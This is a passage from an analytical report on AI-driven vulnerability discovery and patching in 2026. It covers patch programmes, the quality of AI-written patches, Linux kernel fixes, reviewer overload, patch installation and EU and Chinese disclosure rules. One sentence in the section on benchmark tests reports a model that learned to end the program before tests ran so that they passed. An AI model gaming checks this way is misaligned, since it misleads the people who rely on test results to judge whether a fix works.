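Volunteers could also fix flaws quickly when they trusted a report. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws to the maintainers of aiohttp, a library for web traffic, who wrote and accepted all eight fixes within hours.

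#### What the programme had delivered by early November

Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* keeps a running count, which by early November covered 72 codebases.

| Stage | Issues | Share of those reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |
| Patch waiting for a decision | 207 | 10% |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |

Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the patches and were still considering the rest. Trail of Bits lists no rejected patches, so either there were none or it leaves them out. Either way, the patches seem to have been good enough for most maintainers to use.

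In Patch the Planet, 23% of issues have an accepted patch, nearly twice the 12.4% on Anthropic's open-source dashboard. One likely reason is that an engineer writes the patch. Projects also apply to join, so their maintainers probably have time to cooperate, and the program's total may include changes that are easier to accept than a security repair.

Two-thirds of the issues still had no patch, even though the programme was designed around patching. Trail of Bits lists these issues as confirmed, so the remaining work is to fix them. Each selected project gets one engineer for one week, after which the maintainers may be left with a long list of real problems. One maintainer praised the findings and said it would take the project a while to get through them all.

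Trail of Bits publishes other favourable comments. One maintainer said the patches needed only minor changes, and another said the programme had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had had a security audit the year before. The company chose which comments to show. curl's experience was more mixed. By mid-June, its team had confirmed only one vulnerability from its engineer's week of work.

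GitHub and Microsoft tried a similar filter on a smaller scale. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That is an average of 16.5 reports per project, which a small team might be able to read.

### How often AI-written patches work

A security patch has to stop the attack and keep the program working for honest users. Most of a project's tests check only that the program still works. If a program crashes when it opens a certain damaged settings file, an AI model might write a patch that rejects only that exact file. The patch stops the reported crash and passes all the old tests, but a slightly different file still crashes the program.

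*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) measured both requirements. It gave each AI-written patch a functionality score for how much of the program's normal behaviour survived, and a security score of one if the patch stopped the known attack or zero if it didn't. The average security score was 0.251, so about a quarter of the patches stopped the attack. Another 51.4% failed on both functionality and security, which leaves about 23.5% that failed on security alone.

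| Result | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Stopped the known attack | About 25% |
| Kept the program working but left the flaw | About 24% |
| Failed on both security and functionality | About 51% |

Three-quarters of all the patches scored at least 0.968 for functionality, so many of those in the last group must have broken very little of the program. A maintainer who ran only the project's ordinary tests could easily have mistaken such a patch for a nearly finished repair.

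The researchers found no significant link between the two scores, so stopping the attack did not generally require breaking something else. Seventy-nine patches stopped the attack completely and broke nothing else. Most of the others failed because the model chose the wrong kind of repair, not because it made a coding mistake.

Earlier tools did worse. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites research in which automated tools produced testable patches for about 20% of real vulnerabilities. About 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking the program, so the tools properly repaired about 9% of the vulnerabilities.

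#### Tests that a bad patch can pass

Benchmark scores can also exaggerate what models achieve. SWE-bench tests models on real problems from open-source projects and uses the projects' tests to judge the results. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a re-examination in which 31% of the patches that passed did so because the tests were weak. In a further 32.7% of cases, the solution had leaked to the model. The same survey of earlier research describes a model that developers trained to make a set of tests pass and that learned to end the program before the tests ran.

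A patch may also introduce a new flaw. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) compared developers' patches with those of AI models, mainly Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024. According to the summary in *Helpful or Harmful?*, Llama introduced roughly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers across more than 20,000 problems. Automatic scanners can't reliably catch these because they raise so many false alarms. They produced 1,398 alerts for the developers' patches, but only 17 remained after the researchers kept just the ones most scanners agreed on.

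The strongest models of late 2026 probably fail less often than these rates suggest, but the same kinds of mistake still occur. One of the changes Anthropic's scanner proposed to curl in November would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove, and PHP's October repair was incomplete. A better check would rerun the original attack, try variations of it, and have someone who knows the program read the change. Both attack tests can run automatically, which leaves more time for reading the change.

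### 948 patches for the Linux kernel

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the competing systems had to find and fix them without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the programs and produced patches for 11 of them.

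Fifteen months later, on 4 November 2026, OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which reports that one automated run confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. All were of a type that lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives $1,280, presumably from a less rounded total.

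The $1.2 million covers model use at OpenAI's prices. It does not include the salaries of the people who built the system, the time kernel developers spend reviewing the patches, or the work of the companies that put the repaired kernel into their own products, whose owners then have to install it.

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) makes the result sound more complete than it was. OpenAI's system wrote the patches, but a flaw is fixed only once the kernel's maintainers accept a patch and users install it. OpenAI says the maintainers are moving quickly, but the figure of 948 counts the patches the system generated, not those Linux adopted.

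Fadilpašić also reports that a third of the flaws were being discussed in public. A slow review of those flaws would be especially risky, since attackers could follow the discussion too.

Review would cost much less than the run if enough reviewers were available. If each patch takes an experienced kernel developer two hours, the 948 patches need 1,896 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, that is about $190,000, less than a sixth of the cost of the model. But each patch needs a reviewer who knows the relevant part of the kernel, and each part has few such people.

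At $1,270 per patch, $35 million in credits would produce about 27,600 patches, and reviewing them at two hours each would take one person almost 29 years. The Defender Advantage Fund has other purposes and uses a different company's models, so this is not a forecast. But because patches take so long to review, a fund for generating them should also pay people to review them.

### Repair by owners and by volunteers

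Companies that own the code can use the same kind of tool to fix vulnerabilities much faster. Anthropic's Claude Security lets business customers choose which code to scan. It lists each suspected vulnerability with its type, likely severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch.

Since August, the scans have run on Mythos 5. Customers see the findings but can't give the model instructions, so Anthropic can offer them some of the model's ability without giving them direct access. They write the patches with whichever Claude models their company already has.

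In the first three weeks, when the tool still ran on Opus 4.7, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. That was almost 30 times the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which added 208 open-source patches in roughly two months this autumn, or about 24 a week.

OpenAI's Codex Security has produced an even larger total. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*, the tool processed more than 30,000 code repositories between March and late June, and human reviewers confirmed more than 70,000 fixes. It resolved another 500,000 findings automatically.

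| Repair effort | Period | Fixes | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Security customers | Three weeks to 22 May | More than 2,100 | Not stated |
| Codex Security users | March to late June | More than 70,000 confirmed by people | More than 30,000 repositories |
| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | To 2 November | 629 | 5,087 reports |
| Patch the Planet | June to early November | 472 | 2,055 issues |

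The table can't show exactly how much faster owners fix flaws. Anthropic does not say how many customers took part, how serious their flaws were, or how many findings they left unfixed. A company may also fix the easiest flaws first. The total of 70,000 fixes is less striking per repository, at little more than two each.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect owners to be faster. The people who find and fix a flaw work for the same company. That company also gets much of the benefit of the repair it pays for, so it doesn't have the problem of the 10,000 companies and their shared library.

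Owners can also repair a mistake soon after making it. OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' programs, and three of them were found and fixed within days of being introduced. The author of code that is a few days old still remembers writing it, whereas a volunteer may have to repair code that somebody else wrote twenty years ago.

Some of the faster fixes will not reach open source automatically. Most companies build on free libraries, and if a company repairs only its own copy of a library, the other users gain nothing. For them to benefit, the company has to send the repair back to the project, where a maintainer has to review it.

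### What more money could change

In November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 4,458 reports without a known patch. Patch the Planet's figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to write those patches. If each of its 72 codebases had one engineer for one week, the 472 accepted patches come to about 6.6 per engineer-week, or 315 a year for an engineer who works 48 weeks. At that rate, patching all 4,458 would take about 14 engineer-years. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer per year, that would cost about $2.8 million.

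Keeping up with new reports would cost more. Anthropic was sending almost 1,400 a month, which would occupy about 53 engineers and cost $10.6 million a year. The Linux Foundation's $12.5 million could cover about 14 months of that work.

The estimate is crude. Some codebases probably had more than one engineer-week, especially at the start, many of the reports will need no patch, and other finders send reports too. But the companies that fund this work could easily afford even three times the estimated cost, so they could fix any shortage of money for writing patches if they chose to.

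#### Grants that end

New flaws keep turning up after a grant ends. Dusch's position had funding for six months, and Patch the Planet gives selected maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro. A project that reorganises its security work around a paid engineer or a free tool may have more known flaws and less help once that support ends.

Each new model can also find bugs that the last one missed, so a project that fixes all its known bugs this year will probably have more to fix later. Tests and automatic checks remain more useful after a grant ends than a one-off search. But someone has to maintain them, so the PHP Foundation asked for a plan beyond the first six months and began building a team of volunteers around Dusch.

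#### Reviewers who can't keep up

The estimate of 53 engineers also assumes that maintainers accept patches as fast as the engineers write them. The engineers would send nearly 17,000 patches a year to projects whose volunteers already struggle with the reports they receive. Górny points out that a maintainer who receives a fix still has to check whether it solves the problem and whether it breaks something else.

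Linux is under strain even though many companies pay people to work on it. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number of vulnerabilities found per kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, with most of the rise since version 7.0. OpenAI's single run found about half as many as are now found per release. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports that developers also made a record 19,671 changes during the period for adding new code to version 7.4. Most of these changes may not have been security fixes, but they compete for the same reviewers.

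In November, Lorenzo Stoakes gave up several roles reviewing changes to Linux's memory management. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux : un vétéran jette l'éponge* reports that careless AI-written code made up about half of what Stoakes saw. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* cites the volume of submissions and a lack of people to handle them. When an experienced reviewer leaves, the others get more work, and training a replacement takes time even with grant money.

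Linus Torvalds has a more favourable view of the patches that get through. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that in one part of the kernel, BPF, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. If that spreads, maintainers will more often receive a solution along with the problem. Yet Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) notes that Torvalds had recently held some code back from the first test version of 7.4, partly because he had been busy. Both accounts can be true, because good AI patches speed up the work even though bad ones take attention away from them.

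Money can help here, without a new model, if it goes to the reviewers themselves. A company can let an employee spend working hours on a project, or a foundation can pay a volunteer so they can work fewer hours elsewhere. Funding can also pay for someone to reject weak submissions before they reach the people with the rarest knowledge, as Trail of Bits does.

#### Repairs that need a decision

Some flaws remain because every possible repair would cause problems for someone, and somebody has to choose who that will be. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said that the findings had brought up design decisions from 10, 20 or 30 years ago. An AI model can write a patch that reverses such a decision in minutes, but other programs may depend on the old behaviour.

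Maintainers and users may disagree about whether there is a flaw. Górny's example is bugs that let an attacker slow a program down, which are dangerous in some uses and harmless in others. By the time a maintainer has assessed a reported flaw, it may already have a CVE number and a very high severity score. Users' security scanners then keep flagging it until the project changes the code, whatever the maintainer concluded.

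More engineers could have tested more of the possible repairs for PHP's stalled flaw, and might have found one with fewer drawbacks. But the choice of which drawback to accept would still have depended on how PHP's security team made decisions, and changing the team's rules did not require a grant.

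## Getting patches onto machines

A patch protects only the machines that run it. When PHP's developers released their emergency patches on 21 October 2026, each website stayed vulnerable until someone installed them.

### What slows installation down

An organisation has to know that it runs the affected software before it can install a patch. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* therefore starts its advice with a complete inventory. Inventories often miss *edge devices*, the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect an organisation to the internet. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, warns that companies frequently install these devices and then forget about them.

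Testing comes next. Updating a hospital's database software may break its appointment system, so its IT staff first try the update on a few test machines. Many organisations also allow changes only at set times, such as Sunday night. If the tests finish on a Monday, staff must wait six more days to install the patch.

Many patches take effect only after a restart. A large website can send its visitors to a second server during the restart, but an office with a single gateway loses its connection. Mandiant recommends that each network device have a clear owner and that companies stagger patching so that it doesn't interrupt business.

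Some machines can't be patched. The maker may have stopped supporting them, or a supplier may have approved only one version of a medical scanner's software.

### Fixes that miss the version people use

A software project usually works on its next version while still supporting earlier ones. Suppose the developers of a web server are writing version 5 and most users run version 4. A developer who fixes a flaw in version 5 also has to copy the fix into version 4, which is called *backporting*. If nobody does, users of version 4 can install every available update and still be vulnerable.

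Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls this a *backport gap*. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he said a search for such gaps had produced results "in the thousands". That figure counts everything the scan found, so some of the gaps may prove harmless.

The maintainers usually knew that they were fixing a vulnerability. Many of the changes cited a security advisory number, which helped Nisimi find the most serious cases. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so they have to copy each fix to those versions by hand or build a tool that does it. Maintainers of small projects tend to spend their time on features instead. Some projects had created a label for changes that needed backporting and never used it.

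An attacker can search a project's public history in the same way for security fixes that the latest release lacks. Bressers notes that this kind of search used to be very hard and is now very easy.

Chainguard, the company that published its PHP images early, has found a related problem in older versions. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), a Chainguard article in The Hacker News, describes *silent fixes*, where developers repaired a flaw in their newest code, sometimes years ago, but nobody filed a CVE. Security scanners don't report these flaws, and many organisations still run the old versions.

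For its first batch of disclosures, Chainguard chose 50 vulnerabilities that software projects had fixed without announcing them. The projects generally won't repair old versions, because they have since rewritten the code, and they tell users to upgrade instead. Chainguard planned to publish patches for people who can't upgrade yet, along with a list of affected versions that scanners can read.

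### Time to attack and time to install

Whether slow installation does harm depends on when attackers start using a flaw. Researchers measure the two periods separately, and their starting points differ.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures the time from a CVE's publication to the earliest evidence of an attack. Mandiant measures from the patch's release instead (xm4ch1ne, *The find-fix asymmetry*, 2026). Its *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of −7 days, which means attacks began an average of a week before the patch was released.

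The main source on patch installation is Verizon's annual report on data breaches (the DBIR). CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises its results for more than 13,000 organisations and the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) further analyses the more than one billion records, covering four years, that the security company Qualys gave Verizon. Qualys counts *instances*, meaning one flaw on one machine.

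| Data from | Period measured | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 495 flaws added to its list of exploited flaws, January to June 2026 | Median 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Mandiant | Patch release to first observed attack | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Mean of about −7 days |
| Verizon | Detection of a flaw to full patching | Flaws on CISA's list, November 2024 to October 2025 | Median 43 days, up from 32 |
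| Qualys | CISA listing to repair of one instance | 527.3 million instances, 2025 | 35% still open after 28 days, up from 27% |

Only VulnCheck's data come from 2026. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's figures predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery. Patch installation was therefore already slowing before Mythos Preview existed.

#### What the medians hide

Defenders can't count on having the five weeks or so between the median time to patch (43 days) and the median time to attack (80 days). VulnCheck's figures vary widely around their median, as converting its counts to shares shows.

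| First evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

Attackers began exploiting about 39% of the flaws within a month, before a typical organisation had finished patching. They began exploiting another 30% after more than a year, when the only unpatched machines were those their owners had neglected or could not update.

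The table also shows why the median fell by a third, from 120 to 80 days. The share of flaws attacked within 31 days hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, but more of the rest were attacked later in the first year and fewer after that. The fall in the median therefore does not mean that defenders have a third less time for the most urgent flaws.

Mandiant's mean can also mislead because one flaw that spies used in secret for months can pull it far below zero. Suppose attackers first used one flaw 60 days before its patch, a second 5 days before, a third on the same day, and two more 10 and 20 days after. The mean is −7 days, but attackers were ahead of the patch in only two of the five cases.

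A patch released after the first attack can still prevent later ones. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before there was a patch, and three more used it afterwards. Organisations that installed the patch quickly closed the flaw to those three groups.

The installation figures leave out the slowest cases. According to Verizon, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. The other 74% have no completion date, so the 43-day median can hardly include them.

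Abbasi gives a much shorter median of nine days from detection to repair, probably because Qualys counts each machine separately. If a company patches nine of its ten machines by day 9 and the last on day 43, the median machine is patched within nine days, but the company needs 43 days to patch them all.

A company can have a low median patching time and still leave many machines unpatched. If two companies each patch 510 of their 1,000 machines by day 9, both have a median of nine days, even if one patches the rest by day 20 and the other never patches its remaining 490. Qualys's records show a similar backlog, with about 9% of instances, or 47 million, unlikely to be repaired soon.

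### More patches for the same staff

Microsoft's monthly patch releases have grown quickly. In April it fixed 163 flaws, its second-largest release at that time according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. In June it fixed a record 206. In July it fixed 622, about three times as many, after warning customers that its own AI scanning system would uncover a large number of defects, as CyberScoop (2026) reported.

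July's record lasted only until September. Talos counted 1,415 flaws in the October release alone, more than the 1,245 Microsoft fixed in all of 2020, its busiest year until then. The totals depend on which flaws people include. Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026) counts 570 for July instead of 622.

Microsoft combines most Windows fixes in one monthly package, so an administrator with Windows PCs installs roughly as many updates as before, even as the number of fixes grows. But each package now changes more of the system, which leaves more to test, and the administrator can't install only the urgent fixes.

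Across the companies that Qualys monitors, instances of flaws on CISA's list rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. These companies repaired more of them in 2025 than ever before, but the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. Some of that growth may be because Qualys scanned more machines. Verizon's figure is a better guide for a single organisation. The median organisation had to patch 16 of the listed flaws in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

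Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools can't close the gap and that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells. Verizon's analysts were more tentative, suggesting that the data may show a limit on how fast patching can go when people have to check, schedule and approve each change.

Some companies can still hire more people to install patches. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. If each contractor worked 40 hours a week at $100 an hour, they would cost $4 million a week. A small bank that runs much of the same software can't afford that.

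### The outages of 11 to 17 November

Testing a patch before installing it makes an outage less likely but leaves machines exposed for longer. Suppose a patch has a 4% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, and five days of testing would reduce that chance to 1%. Testing then saves an average of $15,000. If a break-in would cost $2 million and an unpatched company faces a 0.1% chance of one each day, the five-day wait adds $10,000 in expected losses, so the company should test first. If attackers start using the flaw and the daily chance rises to 1%, the wait adds $100,000, and the company should install the patch immediately.

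Within one week in mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. A network fault at the aviation agency caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The outages raised the question of whether organisations were now patching too fast.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that officials and companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found.

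The wider claim that hurried patching caused several of these failures is an inference, which Hendrix and Faler take from Wall Street Journal coverage. It is plausible, because organisations were installing record numbers of fixes and any change can break a system. But only the NSA's outage has an official explanation that involves patching, and large companies also have outages without hurried patching. Testing the claim would require knowing what each organisation changed just before its system failed, and whether such failures have become more common since the summer.

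### How much speed organisations need

The record so far suggests that few flaws justify skipping the tests. Rosendahl, writing for Talos in October, argues that "discovery isn't exploitation". He cites the slower growth of CISA's list and how soon flaws are added to it. Of the 2026 flaws on the list, 29% were added on the day they were published, only two percentage points more than in 2025. That share should have jumped if AI were giving attackers a stream of unknown flaws. Rosendahl advises organisations neither to panic nor to relax, and to work through their backlog of old flaws.

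*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws (1.3%) that researchers had found with AI's help. In the same period, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. On this evidence, a flaw found with AI is no more likely to be attacked than any other.

These figures will probably rise, because 30% of exploited flaws come under attack more than a year after publication and many of the 1,061 have not been public long enough for attacks to appear. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) was also more cautious in the summer than Rosendahl in October. It described an "artificial buffer zone" in which the models could already find far more flaws than anyone had published, and suggested that Microsoft's July release might mark the end of that zone.

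In early November, Linus Torvalds said he thought the surge of AI-prompted patches to the Linux kernel had peaked. Even if he is right, the peak comes later for the people who install the patches, because each fix first has to pass through their suppliers. Other software may be at an earlier stage, since researchers have only begun to search much of it for vulnerabilities.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and about 100 other organisations warned in an open letter that time was running out to patch systems before a wave of AI-enabled attacks, according to Ars Technica. Chainguard wrote that it was more worried than it had been in May because it had seen what the models find. It had collected more than 40,000 findings in over 500 open-source projects, and said that disclosing them responsibly was harder than producing fixes.

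*Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction* (2026), a release from the security company Rapid7, counts 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier. It is unclear how much exploitation grew, because the release describes newly exploited flaws as going "from 8% to 40%" in one line and as rising by up to 40%, a much smaller change, in another.

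Most of these companies sell security products or AI models, and so do some of the sceptics. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the sceptics are describing attacks up to the autumn, while the companies are predicting what attackers will do once they have better models. An organisation that has to act before anyone knows who is right can prepare to install a few patches within hours and handle the rest at an ordinary pace, but it needs a way to choose those few.

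### Choosing what to patch first

The traditional method is to sort flaws by severity, a score out of 10 for how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be. But severity does not show whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether an outsider can reach the machine. Ranking by exploitation and exposure adds those two facts. A company might have these four flaws to patch:

| Affected system | Severity | Known attacks | Reachable from the internet | Order |
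| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote-access gateway | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Plug-in on the public website | 8.1 | No | Yes | 2 |
| Payroll server | 9.8 | No | No | 3 |
| Drawing program on one laptop | 9.1 | No | No | 4 |

If the company patched by severity alone, it would fix the payroll server first and the gateway last, even though the gateway has the one flaw that attackers are already using and can reach.

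A company can find out about known attacks from CISA's list or a commercial one. It can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. To judge exposure, the company needs the same inventory it needs for patching. When the US government sets patching deadlines for its own agencies, it now weighs exploitation, exposure, technical impact and whether attackers can automate the attack.

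Past attacks can also show which kinds of product deserve attention. A third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in early 2026 were in content management systems, mostly in WordPress plug-ins. Attackers moved fastest against security tools, developer tools, desktop applications and software for managing company devices.

#### What the ranking misses

Lists of exploited flaws lag behind attacks and differ from one another. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as bait and saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against them, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. An organisation that relied on CISA's list alone would have given the other 49 too low a priority.

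The fastest organisations patch flaws before CISA lists them. Abbasi reports that in 2025 companies repaired 63.7 million instances before listing, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances grew by 78%, so the share repaired before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Flaws without a CVE number, such as those behind Chainguard's silent fixes, do not appear in the ranking. A backport gap may have a CVE, but the record can be wrong about which versions are safe, so the company may cross the flaw off its list.

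Cheap exploits cause a deeper problem, because the ranking relies on attackers continuing to ignore most flaws. They have done so partly because writing an exploit took weeks of skilled work. An exploit that costs *c* and brings in an average of *v* from each of *N* victims is profitable when *Nv* is greater than *c*. If *v* is $500, an exploit that costs $50,000 needs more than 100 victims. One that costs $1,000, roughly the cost of the Firefox exploits in the October experiment with a downloadable model, needs more than two.

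At that price, a flaw in a booking program that a few dozen clinics use could be worth attacking. Such a flaw would never have ranked highly, and an attack on so few victims might not appear on any list. The low rate of exploitation suggests that such attacks have not yet happened on a large scale. Even if they do, exposure will remain a useful guide, because an attacker with a cheap exploit still has to reach the machine.

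### Protection that does not depend on a patching team

In a post on 1 May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for many kinds of software at once. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* names Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, as the author. In passages quoted by Computer Weekly, Whitehouse blames *technical debt*, the weaknesses that build up when companies put off maintenance, and expects AI to cause a "forced correction".

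The NCSC wants organisations to update by default, so that staff have to justify delaying a patch rather than installing it. SQ Magazine (2026) lists two ways to do this. Automatic updates install patches without waiting for someone to act, including on *embedded devices*, which are products with a computer inside, such as cameras and building controls. Hot patching changes a program while it is running, so it doesn't have to wait for a restart.

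Automatic updates also remove the customer's chance to test a patch before it is installed. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Software makers can limit such damage by sending an update to a small share of machines first and stopping if those machines fail. The remaining risk is usually acceptable for a home computer or an office laptop. Where a failure could stop a factory or a hospital ward, the NCSC accepts that automatic updates may not be feasible and recommends basing patching decisions on risk, according to CyberMaterial's *AI accelerates vulnerability discovery*.

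Even where faster patching is possible, it can't stop attacks on zero-days. In Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse argues that organisations also need to put fewer systems on the internet and design their networks better. For instance, a company can put its database server's settings page behind a staff login, so that an outsider who knows of a flaw in the page can't reach it directly.

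Filtering helps protect systems that have to stay public, as Cloudflare's web application firewall did for PHP sites in October. But a filter blocks only the forms of the attack that its authors expected, and it doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the network.

Devices at the edge of the network, such as firewalls, also have flaws. In early 2026 VulnCheck recorded newly exploited flaws in edge devices from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and many other makers. Mandiant notes that these devices can't run the usual software for detecting intruders, so break-ins are hard to notice. An organisation that relies on a firewall to protect unpatched servers therefore has to patch the firewall especially quickly.

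Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after getting in. A hospital that can't update an old scanner can put it on a separate part of the network and let it exchange data only with the computer that stores its images. The scanner still has the flaw, but an attacker who takes over a receptionist's PC can no longer connect to it. The hospital has to keep the list of permitted connections up to date and take special care to protect the computer that stores the images, because that computer can still connect to the scanner.

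For systems that no longer get updates, such as many of the PHP servers, isolation is only a stopgap. Check Point's *The NCSC patch wave is coming* (2026) reports the NCSC's warning that patching alone will not be enough for end-of-life technology, so organisations have to replace it or pay someone to support it. Attackers still target such systems as they age. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* reports that almost a third of the flaws attackers used most in 2025 had been public for more than ten years.

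## What governments require, and what they may keep secret

Companies can usually decide when to patch their servers and whether to disclose a break-in, but governments now limit both choices for some organisations. Governments also pay for the public catalogues that identify flaws, and some of their agencies use unpatched flaws to spy on foreign computers. A government that learns of a flaw may therefore have reasons both to get it fixed and to keep it secret.

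### Europe's 24-hour warning

Since 11 September 2026, makers of products that contain software have had to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a vulnerability in a product sold in the EU, or when a severe incident affects its security. The duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that mostly applies from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide to the reporting rules, lists these deadlines:

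| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours |
| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available | One month |

The maker reports once, through an online platform, to both a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*.

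Most private embargoes are unaffected because, according to TechTarget, a maker does not have to report a vulnerability it patches before anyone exploits it. The reporting duty also falls on makers, not finders. Anthropic can disclose a hundred flaws to a router company without either company having to tell a government, as long as attackers have not exploited any of them.

The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. A similar question divided Chainguard and the PHP Foundation in October, when companies had seen attempts but no confirmed break-in. A maker in that position must now decide within a day whether its legal duty under the Act applies.

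The rule can make an embargo harder to keep once an attack succeeds. Suppose several manufacturers are secretly preparing a fix for a shared library, and on day 12 one of them learns that someone has broken into a customer's router through the flaw. It must send a warning by day 13, even if the others need three more weeks to finish the fix. The national team normally passes the warning to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is on sale. If all 27 national teams and ENISA receive it, and we assume for illustration that each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 25%.

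More than 50 security experts raised this objection in an open letter in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law. They feared that governments would collect a list of unpatched flaws that spies could use or steal. The final text lets a national team delay forwarding a report, for example during a coordinated disclosure. The remaining risk seems acceptable in most cases, since at least one attacker already knows of the flaw and other victims need a warning. It is harder to justify if the attacker has hit a single target and the patch is days away.

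Open-source projects have lighter duties. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that open-source stewards, such as foundations that support a project, must report to the extent that they take part in developing a product. They will start using the platform "once applicable", according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Volunteers who give their code away outside any business don't count as manufacturers.

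From December 2027 the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, such as a library, to report it to the component's maintainer. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it will have to share the code rather than repair only its own copy.

### China's two-day rule

Under Chinese regulations in force since 1 September 2021, a maker of network products must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. Finders may not normally publish a flaw before the maker has a fix. They may not give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

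The log4j flaw of 2021 showed how this requirement conflicts with ordinary disclosure. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the flaw and followed the customs of coordinated disclosure by privately telling the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains log4j. The ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

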